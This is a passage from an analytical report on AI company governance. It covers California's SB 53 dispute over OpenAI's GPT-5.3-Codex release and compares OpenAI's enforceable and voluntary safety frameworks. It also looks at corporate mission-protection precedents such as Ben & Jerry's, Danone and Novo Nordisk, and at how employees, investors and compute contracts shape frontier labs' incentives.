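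Outsiders can easily check whether each company has hired an auditor by the deadline, but it will be harder to tell whether the auditor is any good. Whether auditors may publish their findings, and whether a company may replace one it dislikes, will probably depend on their contracts and the January standards. Because the Accord is voluntary, there is no obvious court remedy if a company misses the deadline. The administration could still respond through government contracts or new rules, but it might overlook a lapse by a company it favours.

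### Did releasing GPT-5.3-Codex break SB 53?

The first public allegation of an SB 53 violation came about a month after the law took effect. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model the company treated as having High capability in cybersecurity.

A table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists what that rating requires, including safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment". The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place and had therefore broken a framework that SB 53 required it to follow.

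OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High hacking ability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) called OpenAI's wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it.

The wording favours the Midas Project's interpretation. The table mentions long-range autonomy only in the column that explains the risk, and the column that lists the safeguards has no such condition. OpenAI's interpretation is not absurd, because a reader could use the stated risk to interpret the safeguard, but a company that wanted the condition could easily have written it among the safeguards.

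Even on its own interpretation, OpenAI would probably have had to add the safeguards if it had judged autonomy by the standard it used for hacking. It rated the model High for hacking because it could not rule that level out. For long-range autonomy, it admitted that it had no robust tests and relied on substitutes. The system card also reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on hard hacking tasks after "tens of hours of analysis". That is a reason for caution, though it does not prove the model could carry out an attack alone.

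The facts are otherwise fairly clear. OpenAI monitored the model inside the company, but only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this would not be enough for a formal safeguards report. If the Midas Project has interpreted the framework correctly, OpenAI very likely failed to follow it. SB 53 excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith, but that exemption does not cover such a failure.

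Nobody has ruled on the question. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law and would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The Midas Project could not sue in the state's place. The office was still building its expertise that month. The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) describes its "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program".

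By early December, the state had not announced an SB 53 case over the release. Its September subpoena concerned the Hugging Face attack, although the California Attorney General's Office's announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), adds that the office was monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California law. The state's November lawsuit relies on older laws with remedies that SB 53 lacks, so choosing those laws does not show that the state thinks the February allegation was weak.

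### Do enforceable promises come out narrower?

A company that can be fined for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* for SB 53 and the EU Code, so comparing it with the Preparedness Framework shows which commitments the company was willing to make legally enforceable.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 | Stricter |
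|---|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion | 2026 |
| Main risks | Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Adds nuclear and radiological risks, manipulation and a broader loss of control | 2026 |
| Model at the top danger level | Halt development until safeguards are specified | No halt clause; development can continue if OpenAI finds the remaining risk acceptable | 2025 |
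| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covers significant internal agents | Covers them "in some cases" | 2025 |
| Outside testing | OpenAI "will work with" third parties if it thinks a model needs deeper testing and it is feasible | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" | 2025 |
| Careless rivals | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, on conditions | No such clause | 2026 |
| Changes | Review at least once a year | Yearly review, and publication of material changes with reasons within 30 days | 2026 |

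The most telling difference is that the document California can enforce leaves out the promise to stop, although both documents define the top level for cybersecurity in almost the same way. When Astra reached that level in August and some of its training continued, OpenAI departed from the Preparedness Framework but probably not from the enforceable document.

The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation would also be harder to make now because the 2026 document has no specific rule about misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. It commits OpenAI to measures that OpenAI itself judges "appropriate."

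But the newer document, which Not For Private Gain called "watered-down", is stronger in some ways. It covers much smaller disasters and more kinds of risk, though OpenAI describes its levels for manipulation and most of those for loss of control as exploratory. It also doesn't permit OpenAI to relax its safeguards when a rival is careless, although a promise of "appropriate" safeguards leaves some room for that.

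The changes in OpenAI's new document follow the law fairly closely. SB 53 sets the 50-person and $1 billion thresholds and requires developers to publish changes within 30 days, and the EU Code names manipulation and loss of control as risks. The new document is stricter on those points, but OpenAI promised less than before where the law let it decide, such as on halting development or using outside testers.

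OpenAI can reasonably reply that it took nothing away. OpenAI (2026) announced that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. The 2026 document is also only the public summary of what OpenAI commits to under the EU Code, so European regulators may see more detail. California could still allege a misleading statement if OpenAI publicly claimed to follow the older framework and did not.

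Anthropic made a similar choice just before SB 53 took effect, publishing a Frontier Compliance Framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, finds the framework much thinner than the policy, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. Both companies kept their more ambitious promises in a document that the state cannot enforce directly, as one would expect if the threat of a fine made them more careful about what they promised. But two companies are a small sample, and lawyers tend to draft any legal document cautiously.

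Binding rules can distort how companies measure their models' capabilities, as well as how they draft their pledges. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, recalled "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because crossing a threshold could have forced a very expensive slowdown. He does not think Anthropic gave in to the pressure. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex also depended on a judgement about whether a model had crossed a threshold, and the company that wanted to release the model made that judgement.

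Lawmakers could respond by setting more of the content themselves. Gallagher points to American accounting, in which an independent board writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees the board. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, argues that SB 53's flexibility is a strength because the technology changes too quickly for officials to write good standards. His argument is sound against putting detailed tests in a statute, but weaker against requiring companies to file the framework they actually use or to give notice before they weaken it.

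Dario Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026. He proposed laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Anthropic could afford to comply more easily than a small rival. But the waiting period would also delay Anthropic, and its board could not vote to remove the requirement.

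## What happened when older companies tried similar arrangements?

Companies outside AI have used purpose clauses, mission boards, foundations and family trusts for decades. Some of these arrangements have been through a share price collapse, a takeover or a long lawsuit.

### A certificate and two purpose clauses

Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, had no social purpose in its charter. From 2012 it relied on certification as a "B Corp" by B Lab, a nonprofit that grades companies on how they treat staff, communities and the environment. B Lab's *How can Ben & Jerry’s be a Certified B Corporation* explains that directors of certified companies must also have a legal duty to consider everyone their decisions affect, and that shareholders must be able to enforce that duty. For a Delaware company like Etsy, that meant becoming a PBC.

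Etsy listed its shares in April 2015 without converting to a public benefit corporation, and warned investors that losing its B Corp certification could harm its reputation. Posner (2015) pointed out that conversion then needed the votes of 90% of the stock. Delaware cut this threshold to two-thirds a few months later.

In May 2017, the investment firms TPG and Dragoneer disclosed stakes of 4.3% and 3.7% in Etsy and urged it to raise its value for shareholders, according to Market Realist's *Etsy in 2017* (2018). That year Etsy replaced its chief executive and cut 22% of its staff. In November the new chief executive, Josh Silverman, gave up Etsy's B Corp status. EcommerceBytes' *Etsy Gives Up B Corp Status to Maintain Corporate Structure* quotes his reason, that converting the corporate structure was "complicated, and untested" for a public company.

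This reason had some merit, since no listed company had yet converted. But the only penalty B Lab could impose was withdrawing its label, and Etsy had decided it didn't need it. Etsy's share price more than doubled over the following year.

In February 2021, Veeva, which sells software to drug companies, became the first listed company to convert to a public benefit corporation. Delaware had eased its rules on conversion by then, and about 99% of the votes cast were in favour. Veeva's stated purpose is to make the industries it serves more productive and to create high-quality jobs. Few profitable decisions would conflict with that purpose, which may be why investors agreed. No public dispute appears to have tested the purpose clause.

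In June 2020, shareholders of the French food company Danone amended its statutes, the French equivalent of a charter, to include a mission of bringing health through food to as many people as possible. About 99% approved, according to a New York Times article quoted in Econlib's *Danone and the future of shareholder capitalism*. Emmanuel Faber, the chairman and chief executive, said Danone had "toppled the statue of Milton Friedman", the economist who argued that companies should pursue only profit (Cantale, 2021).

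French law requires more outside scrutiny of such a mission than Delaware law does. A committee monitors the mission, and an independent body checks the company's progress. If the company falls short, anyone with a legitimate interest can ask a court to take away its status as a mission-driven company, but the court cannot make it carry out the mission.

On March 1, 2021, Danone (2021) announced its board's "unanimous support" for Faber. Two weeks later, the board removed him. Artisan Partners and Bluebell, two investment funds that had called for his removal, together owned less than 6% of the company, according to The Conversation's *Danone’s CEO has been ousted for being progressive*. The funds blamed Faber for poor results and bad investments. White and Barzic (2021), in *Danone board ousts boss Faber after activist pressure*, confirm that Danone's sales and margins had grown more slowly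 than some rivals'.

Danone kept its mission after Faber left, and nearly all of its investors had approved that mission nine months before his removal, so his removal is weak evidence that they opposed it. His removal does show that a purpose clause doesn't protect the job of the manager who championed it. An AI company's chief executive who delayed a model and then missed a revenue target could also be removed.

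Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears most major company disputes in the state, did not issue its first decision about PBCs until July 29, 2026, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The case involved MPower Financing, a student lender that had agreed to borrow about $28 million from investment funds. The funds could then choose a majority of MPower's board. If they converted their debt into shares, the other stockholders' combined stake would fall from 74.5% to 15%.

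Some of those stockholders sued. Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) reports that the court found that PBC directors have no duty to get the highest price. The ruling supports the idea that an AI developer's board could accept a lower bid from a more careful buyer. But the same freedom can help directors who hand control of the company to its financiers.

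### The Ben & Jerry's board that could not sue

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to keep a separate board to protect the ice cream maker's social mission. Seven of the 11 seats went to independent directors, who would choose their own successors, as Anthropic's trustees do. Unilever's chief counsel at the time said the arrangement was perpetual: "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock." The remark appears in the Ben & Jerry’s Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a brief for the people now suing the parent company.

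The merger agreement, reproduced in *Declaration of Ben Cohen* (Cohen, 2022), gave the board considerable authority but specified who could enforce each part.

| Subject | What the agreement provided | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent directors | Unilever must elect the people they nominate, and may remove one only if a majority of them asks | Individual directors and rejected nominees |
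| Social mission | The board has "primary responsibility" | Only the parties, Unilever's American subsidiary and Ben & Jerry's itself |
| Brand | The board can block products, marketing and licences that it reasonably finds damaging | Only the parties |
| Chief executive | Unilever decides, after consulting a committee of the board in good faith | Only the parties |
| First payment to the company's charitable foundation | At least $5 million | The foundation |
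| Certain staff benefits and bonuses | Unilever must provide them | Two named individuals acting together, with Unilever paying their legal fees |

The final agreement gave two people the right to sue Unilever at its own expense, but only over a few clauses, which did not include the social mission. Food Online (2000), however, reported that two directors could sue if Unilever violated the agreement. B Lab later noted a "lack of clarity" about whether the board could sue.

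This hardly mattered for about twenty years. The independent directors say they stopped a factory in Vermont from closing and resisted cheaper ingredients. Unilever paid the foundation more than $68 million over 24 years. Most of this probably helped the brand, so Unilever had little reason to object.

That changed in 2021, when Ben & Jerry's announced it would end sales in the occupied West Bank. Unilever responded by selling the rights to the brand there without the board's consent. The directors sued in July 2022. A judge refused to block the plan because they had not shown that it would hurt the social mission or confuse customers, as CBS News' *Judge rejects Ben & Jerry's bid to block ice cream sales* reported. In the settlement that December, Unilever promised to respect the board's authority and make charitable payments.

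In November 2024, the directors sued again. They accused Unilever of blocking statements that called for a ceasefire in Gaza, and later of suppressing criticism of President Trump and forcing out a sympathetic chief executive. Unilever denied censoring the company and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily.

While the case was pending, Unilever spun off its ice cream business as The Magnum Ice Cream Company in December 2025. Within about ten days, Ben & Jerry's introduced a nine-year term limit and ousted the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, who had joined in 2007 (BNN Bloomberg's *Ben & Jerry’s ousts board chair Mittal*, 2025). The limit applied retroactively and disqualified two more directors. By late January, six of the eight board members were gone, and the remaining two both had links to Magnum or Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors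 Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

The agreement barred Unilever from removing an independent director unless the others asked. The foundation argues in its brief that an eligibility rule written to exclude the sitting directors amounts to removal. Magnum says its changes follow the merger agreement (McQuiston, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum*). It also accuses Mittal of "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" conduct (Claims Journal, 2026, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*). She is suing for defamation.

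On August 21, 2026, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth. DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026) quotes him as acknowledging that the board's authority was "in tension" with the limits on its directors' power to sue. He still enforced those limits, ruling that the directors could not sue on the company's behalf. They may still challenge the new eligibility rules and seek the missed payments in their own names, according to Stempel's *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*.

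Days later, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace the foundation. Co-founder Ben Cohen considers the appointments improper, while the company says it is restoring the governance the agreement requires (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). The new directors have experience in areas such as civil rights and economic equity (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission*), so they may still disagree with Magnum in public.

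The board could easily see what it regarded as breaches, but it lacked standing to act on most of them. A right to sue would also have given it a veto over changes, because the agreement required an outsider's signature to change any clause that the outsider could enforce.

The directors also depended on Unilever to elect the people they nominated. Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's nonprofit are in a stronger position because their shares let them elect directors without an owner's cooperation. But Delaware allows a company's bylaws to set qualifications for directors, so even these holders need protection against an eligibility rule designed to exclude their candidates.

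### Novo Nordisk's foundation replaces the board

Through a holding company, the charitable Novo Nordisk Foundation has about 28% of the shares and 77% of the votes in Novo Nordisk, the Danish drugmaker that makes Ozempic. The foundation's statutes require it to give the company a stable basis and to support science and humanitarian causes.

In 2025, Novo Nordisk was losing ground to its American rival Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs, and its shares had lost more than half their value in about a year. The company announced in May that its chief executive would leave. The board then wanted to bring in a few new directors and keep some continuity, while the foundation wanted a much larger change to the board.

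On October 21, Novo Nordisk announced that its chair, Helge Lund, and six other directors would leave the board. Shareholders elected the foundation's candidates on November 14. The new chair was Lars Rebien Sørensen, a former chief executive of Novo Nordisk who also chaired the foundation.

The foundation got its way in less than four weeks and faced no staff revolt like the one at OpenAI in 2023. This is good evidence that a foundation with most of the votes can replace a board. But the foundation acted because it thought the board had responded too slowly to the market. A nonprofit owner can use this power to make a company compete harder as easily as to restrain it.

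### Do foundation-owned companies do better?

Denmark has more than a thousand foundations that own businesses, including the main owners of the brewer Carlsberg and the shipping company Maersk. Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, has studied these foundations with colleagues for decades.

In a 2004 study, Thomsen and Caspar Rose found that foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange performed at least as well as other companies listed there. This surprised many economists, who had expected companies to do badly when no owner stood to profit personally.

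Thomsen and three colleagues studied a broader set of Danish companies in 2018 and found that those owned by foundations had less debt, replaced their managers less often and survived longer than companies with other owners. Advocates of foundation ownership often cite an estimate from this line of research that about 60% of foundation-owned companies survive for 40 years, compared with about 10% of others.

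That gap probably exaggerates the effect of foundation ownership. Founders usually hand over a company only after it has succeeded. Suppose that 250 of every 1,000 new companies reach the age of 20 and 100 reach the age of 40. If founders gave only 20-year-old companies to foundations, and the foundations made no difference at all, the survival rates would be

$$\frac{100}{250}=40\%\quad\text{for foundation-owned companies, and}\quad\frac{100}{1{,}000}=10\%\quad\text{for all companies.}$$

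Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing companies of the same age, size and industry, but other differences are harder to remove. A founder who gives away a company may have run it more patiently from the start. Some founders give theirs away because they have no heirs who want the business, and others do it to save tax. Foundation ownership also suits companies that can grow from their own profits, because selling many new shares would weaken the foundation's control.

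Thomsen and Henry Hansmann, a law professor at Yale, avoided part of this problem by comparing more than a hundred Danish foundation-owned companies with one another. Companies tended to be more profitable if their foundation kept more distance from management, for example by having separate boards. This may be because a foundation's directors judge managers more objectively when they do not share responsibility for the managers' decisions. However, better-run groups may simply be more likely to separate their boards.

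If distance between a foundation and its company does help, OpenAI's arrangement looks weak, since nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. Novo Nordisk reduced that distance too when it made the foundation's chair the chair of its own board. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* says such companies seem to do well when the foundation's directors think of themselves as "virtual owners", and doubts that Anthropic's trustees will do so while they serve one-year terms.

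The Danish results may not carry over to America. A Danish public authority supervises these foundations and can dismiss their directors, but no equivalent authority is known to oversee Anthropic's trust. America has also had few foundation-owned companies to study since a 1969 tax law generally stopped private foundations from holding more than 20% of a company's voting stock. All these studies measured the companies' own success, not whether foundation-owned companies do less harm to other people.

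### The families behind two newspapers

Lichtenberg sees a precedent for Anthropic's shares at The New York Times. The Ochs-Sulzberger family trust holds almost all of the company's Class B shares, which make up less than 1% of the total but elect about 70% of the directors. The trust's stated aim is to keep the newspaper independent and "unselfishly devoted to the public welfare".

The family kept this control despite investor protests and financial trouble. In 2007, as newspaper revenue fell, investors protested by withholding about 42% of the public shareholders' votes for directors. Morgan Stanley's fund managers, who had led the campaign, gave up and sold their stake that autumn. In 2009, the company suspended its dividend and borrowed $250 million from the Mexican billionaire Carlos Slim at about 14% interest. The newspaper recovered by selling digital subscriptions.

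The Bancroft family had similar power at Dow Jones, which publishes The Wall Street Journal. It held about 64% of the votes in 2007, when Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation offered $60 a share, roughly two-thirds above the market price. The family hesitated, but enough members accepted for the sale to go through. The sale agreement created a committee to protect the Journal's editorial independence. When the top editor resigned under pressure the next year, the committee learned of it only after the decision had been made.

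Both families had enough votes to refuse a buyer, but only one wanted to. Anthropic's trustees would be less tempted by an offer than its founders, who own valuable stock.

### DeepMind's missing independence

DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, tried to secure its independence after being sold. Google bought it in January 2014 and agreed to set up an ethics board and to keep DeepMind's technology out of military use. Hal Hodson reported in a 2019 article for The Economist's magazine *1843* that a contract gave the ethics board ultimate control of any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind built. Google never named the board's members or published the contract, so outsiders could not tell whether it had any force.

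DeepMind's founders also negotiated for several years for a separate legal structure, which at one point resembled that of a nonprofit. They argued that a single company should not control such powerful technology. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that the talks had ended without a deal. Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, in 2023.

Google had little reason to agree. It owned DeepMind outright and paid its bills. DeepMind lost about £477 million in 2019, and Google's parent company wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt that year. The founders could threaten to quit, but they would have had to leave behind the computers, the patents and much of the staff.

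Ben & Jerry's had negotiated from a better position. According to the foundation's brief, Unilever designed the independent board to make its bid stand out, so the founders got their terms while Unilever was still trying to win the deal. A small AI developer that hopes to keep its safety mission after a takeover would need to settle the terms before it signs and give someone outside the buyer the power to enforce them.

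### How AI developers differ

These companies needed far less money from outsiders than AI developers do. The New York Times got through its worst crisis with a $250 million loan, while Anthropic has roughly $900 billion in contractual commitments. A company that has to raise money repeatedly gives investors and suppliers many chances to ask for better terms, as in OpenAI's 2025 restructuring.

AI also changes much faster. In the second Ben & Jerry's lawsuit, the court took 21 months to rule on who could sue, and the parent company replaced most of the board in the meantime. An AI developer could release several generations of models in that time. A right to sue would therefore help most if a court could quickly order the company to wait, but the power to halt a release would often be more useful.

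The largest difference between these companies and AI developers is who could be harmed. Ben & Jerry's has a commercial reason to protect its brand, and readers can cancel a newspaper they no longer trust. A dangerous AI model could harm people who have never dealt with its developer. Novo Nordisk's products can also harm people, but regulators must approve a new drug before the company can sell it, whatever its foundation wants. No American law requires such approval for a new AI model.

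## Which stakeholders gain leverage under each design?

The Ben & Jerry's directors had formal authority over the company's mission, but Unilever controlled the money and the jobs. AI companies have a similar gap between formal rights and actual power. Amazon and Google cannot vote for Anthropic's directors, yet Anthropic runs on their data centres. OpenAI's employees have no formal say over its board, but in 2023 they helped reverse its decision to fire Sam Altman. Each group's leverage also depends on what it can find out, since it cannot object to dangers it doesn't know about.

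### What employees know and can say

Employees usually learn about a dangerous model before anyone else, but a company can make it expensive for them to talk. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left over safety concerns, refused to sign. He said the shares at stake made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

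Altman apologized within days. OpenAI released most former employees from their promise not to criticize the company and said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares. The nonprofit controlled OpenAI at the time, but the pressure to drop the terms came from the press and staff.

The following month, former OpenAI employees warned in an open letter that AI companies stifle criticism and oversight, according to The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough*. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal activity, and much of what worried these employees was legal. California's SB 53 has since closed part of that gap.

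In July 2026, about 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signers included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders.

Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signers demanded nothing from their own employers because they believed that competition stops any company from slowing down alone. The statement could therefore help a government that wants to slow the whole industry, but it would give little support to a board that wanted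 its company to stop by itself.

That November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Outsiders cannot test those models, so they depend on employees for this kind of warning.

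Employees who want more caution have less leverage when they threaten to quit than the 700 OpenAI employees who wanted Altman back and had jobs waiting at Microsoft. An engineer who thinks AI development is moving too fast gains little by joining a rival that is moving just as fast, and a single engineer who leaves the industry is easier to replace than 700 people who leave together.

### Amoral drift

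The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to shed their social commitments over time. Suppose a bidder offers to buy a careful company and run it more profitably but less safely. A shareholder might give up $10,000 to prevent this, but with a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the outcome, refusing the offer is worth only one cent to them. They therefore sell, and so do the other shareholders. Boards that expect such a bid may abandon their safety commitments first, so that nobody can profit by taking over.

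*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that AI companies have guarded against pressure from investors but neglected a greater threat from "superstakeholders," the engineers and suppliers they depend on. Young companies have little cash, so they pay these superstakeholders partly in shares, which makes them want profit as much as any investor does. Engineers can also cripple the company by leaving, and suppliers can do so by withholding computing power.

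The chapter's account of OpenAI's 2023 crisis is openly speculative, and employees had other reasons to back Altman, including loyalty and the board's failure to explain itself. But they also had a lot of money at stake. OpenAI's valuation rose from $29 billion to $80 billion between two sales of employees' shares, and the second sale closed a few months after Altman's return.

Suppose a rushed launch has a 90% chance of raising the share price by 30% and a 10% chance of causing a disaster that halves it. An employee with $5 million of stock gains, on average,

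$$\$5\text{ million}\times(0.9\times 30\%-0.1\times 50\%)=\$1.1\text{ million}.$$

An employee paid only a salary gains nothing if a launch succeeds and may lose their job if it fails, so they have a selfish reason to prefer caution. They still have no financial reason to consider the harm to strangers.

Shares can also make employees more independent. Someone who has already sold several million dollars' worth can afford to resign on principle, and Anthropic's listing will put more of its staff in that position. Employees who cannot yet sell their shares have the most to lose.

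The chapter suggests linking pay to safety. Employees would receive more shares after, say, three years if the company met its safety goals, and fewer if it had accidents. Whoever measured safety would have great influence over employees' pay, so the chapter favours an outside referee similar to Anthropic's trust. Three years may be too short to reveal a serious danger, but a much longer wait would put off recruits. The scheme would also give employees a reason to hide accidents, unless it rewarded people for reporting them.

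Anthropic's employees hold Class E stock, which gives them a vote in disputes over one of the trust's directors. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that employees lose this stock if they join a competitor. This keeps rivals' staff out of Anthropic's governance, but it also takes the vote away from employees who leave for a company they consider safer.

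### Investors without votes

Amazon's and Google's Class N shares carry no general voting rights, but each company owns enough stock to sue alone over Anthropic's balancing duty. Both would be more likely to complain about a costly delay than about a reckless launch.

Their business contracts give them more leverage. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, reports that the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft accounted for about 44% of Anthropic's sales between January and September 2026, compared with 11% in 2023. These companies sell their own competing models and can see Anthropic's prices and terms on their platforms. Anthropic also warns investors that cloud providers may put their own computing needs, or those of its rivals, ahead of Anthropic's.

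Investors can also keep influence by paying in stages. Nolan (2026) reported that Google committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic in April 2026 but paid only $10 billion immediately. Rijo found that Google can tie the other $30 billion to revenue targets, which Anthropic has redacted from the public contracts. If a delayed launch made Anthropic miss a target, it could lose funding as well as sales. This risk raises $G$, the inequality's term for the gain from breaking or dropping a safety promise.

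Google would also hurt itself if it pushed Anthropic too hard, because its stake was worth about $147 billion at the offer price. Amazon's was worth about $161 billion, so neither company would want to seriously damage Anthropic over one late model. They are more likely to use their leverage quietly, when they negotiate prices or decide who gets scarce chips.

Microsoft has a stronger formal position at OpenAI. Under the agreement the two companies announced in October 2025, Microsoft received about 27% of OpenAI's new public benefit corporation and the right to use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, and OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The companies may have changed some of these terms since.

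Microsoft cannot choose OpenAI's directors, because only the nonprofit can do that. But it could probably stop other investors from removing one. Removal takes two-thirds of the stockholders' votes, and if each share has one vote, the 2025 stakes left everyone except Microsoft and the nonprofit with only

$$100\%-27\%-26\%=47\%.$$

Microsoft could also fall back on its rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI's board slowed the company down. Altman once told an interviewer that losing Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyze OpenAI's work. OpenAI has since signed large contracts with Oracle, Amazon and others, which make it less dependent on Microsoft but increase its financial obligations.

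### How computing contracts raise the cost of delay

Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033, and $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, whether or not it uses the computers. If it spread the payments evenly over the 88 and 120 months, it would owe

$$\frac{\$121.3\text{ billion}}{88}+\frac{\$110\text{ billion}}{120}\approx\$2.3\text{ billion a month},$$

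or about $14 billion over a six-month delay.

Anthropic must pay for the compute it has committed to buy whether or not it launches a new model, so these commitments make lost revenue harder to survive but do not themselves make a delay more expensive. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that most of Anthropic's customers can cut their usage or leave at short notice, and quotes the company's warning that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

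Some suppliers are also lenders. The chipmaker Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes instead of cash as rent for chips. Rijo reports that the notes carry 9% interest a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a "Breach Period", and that each quarter's interest is added to the debt. A lender mainly wants to be repaid, so the notes give Broadcom a reason to prefer that Anthropic avoid big risks. But Broadcom also owns Anthropic shares, which would gain value if a risky launch succeeded. Neither as a lender nor as a shareholder would it welcome a long pause.

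For now, Anthropic could afford to hold back one new model for six months. It had about $131 billion on hand when it filed its prospectus, according to Mowshowitz. That would cover nearly two years of contractual payments at the rate due in the year after September 2026, although it also has salaries and other costs. It could also keep selling its existing models during the delay. The greater risk is that customers would move to a better model and not come back.

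### Would an honest overseer give in?

In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, a 2026 law review article, Gad Weiss argues that even overseers who care only about the public may yield to investors. In his example, a start-up's product has a net value to society of $V$, and a safety feature would add 10. The company's only investor threatens to let it go bust unless it releases the product at once, without the feature. If the company fails, society gets nothing from the product.

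| Value without the feature | Value with it | What the overseer does if left alone | What the overseer does under threat | Loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | Releases nothing | Releases nothing | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Adds the feature and releases | Lets the company fail | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Adds the feature and releases | Releases without the feature | 10 |

The overseer gives way only in the last case, where the product does some good even without the feature. An overseer who refused every compromise could resist the threat but would also deprive people of useful products. A board that accepts a weaker safeguard to keep its funding may therefore be sincere, and it is hard for outsiders to tell whether it acted on principle or out of greed.

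The example depends on a believable threat. It fits a young company with three months of cash and one investor, but not Anthropic, which has $131 billion and several large investors who would lose heavily if it failed. The same reasoning still applies to milder threats, such as losing a place in the queue for chips.

Weiss also doubts that outsiders always make better decisions. They have fewer conflicts of interest than founders, but they know less about the technology and may block a safe product because they distrust the founders who vouch for it. This is a good reason to give overseers their own expert staff, but a weaker reason to leave founders unsupervised, because the people who best understand a danger may also profit most from ignoring it.

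These structures can also make it harder to raise money. Venture capitalists usually want a say in when a company is sold, so they may pay less per share if outsiders can block a sale. Founders may work less hard for a company that can dismiss them over a disputed safety judgement. Weiss cites a study that found only 707 investments in Delaware PBCs from 2013 to 2019, compared with about 50,000 venture capital investments in all. He concludes that such structures are "fragile" and suit only a few celebrated start-ups with unusual bargaining power.

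OpenAI's history supports Weiss, because it gave up its cap on profits as it needed more capital. Anthropic's listing is evidence against his view. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that PBC status might lead some investors to discount the stock, but the shares sold above the planned price range. The few celebrated companies that Weiss treats as exceptions are also the ones building the most powerful models, so his findings are a better argument against requiring every AI start-up to have a trust than against asking frontier developers to have one.

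### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A government can put more pressure on an AI company than any other customer can. In early 2026, the US Department of Defense wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by sanctioning Anthropic under two supply-chain laws, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. The company's defence contract was worth up to $200 million, a small part of its revenue, but the sanctions also threatened its sales to other military contractors.

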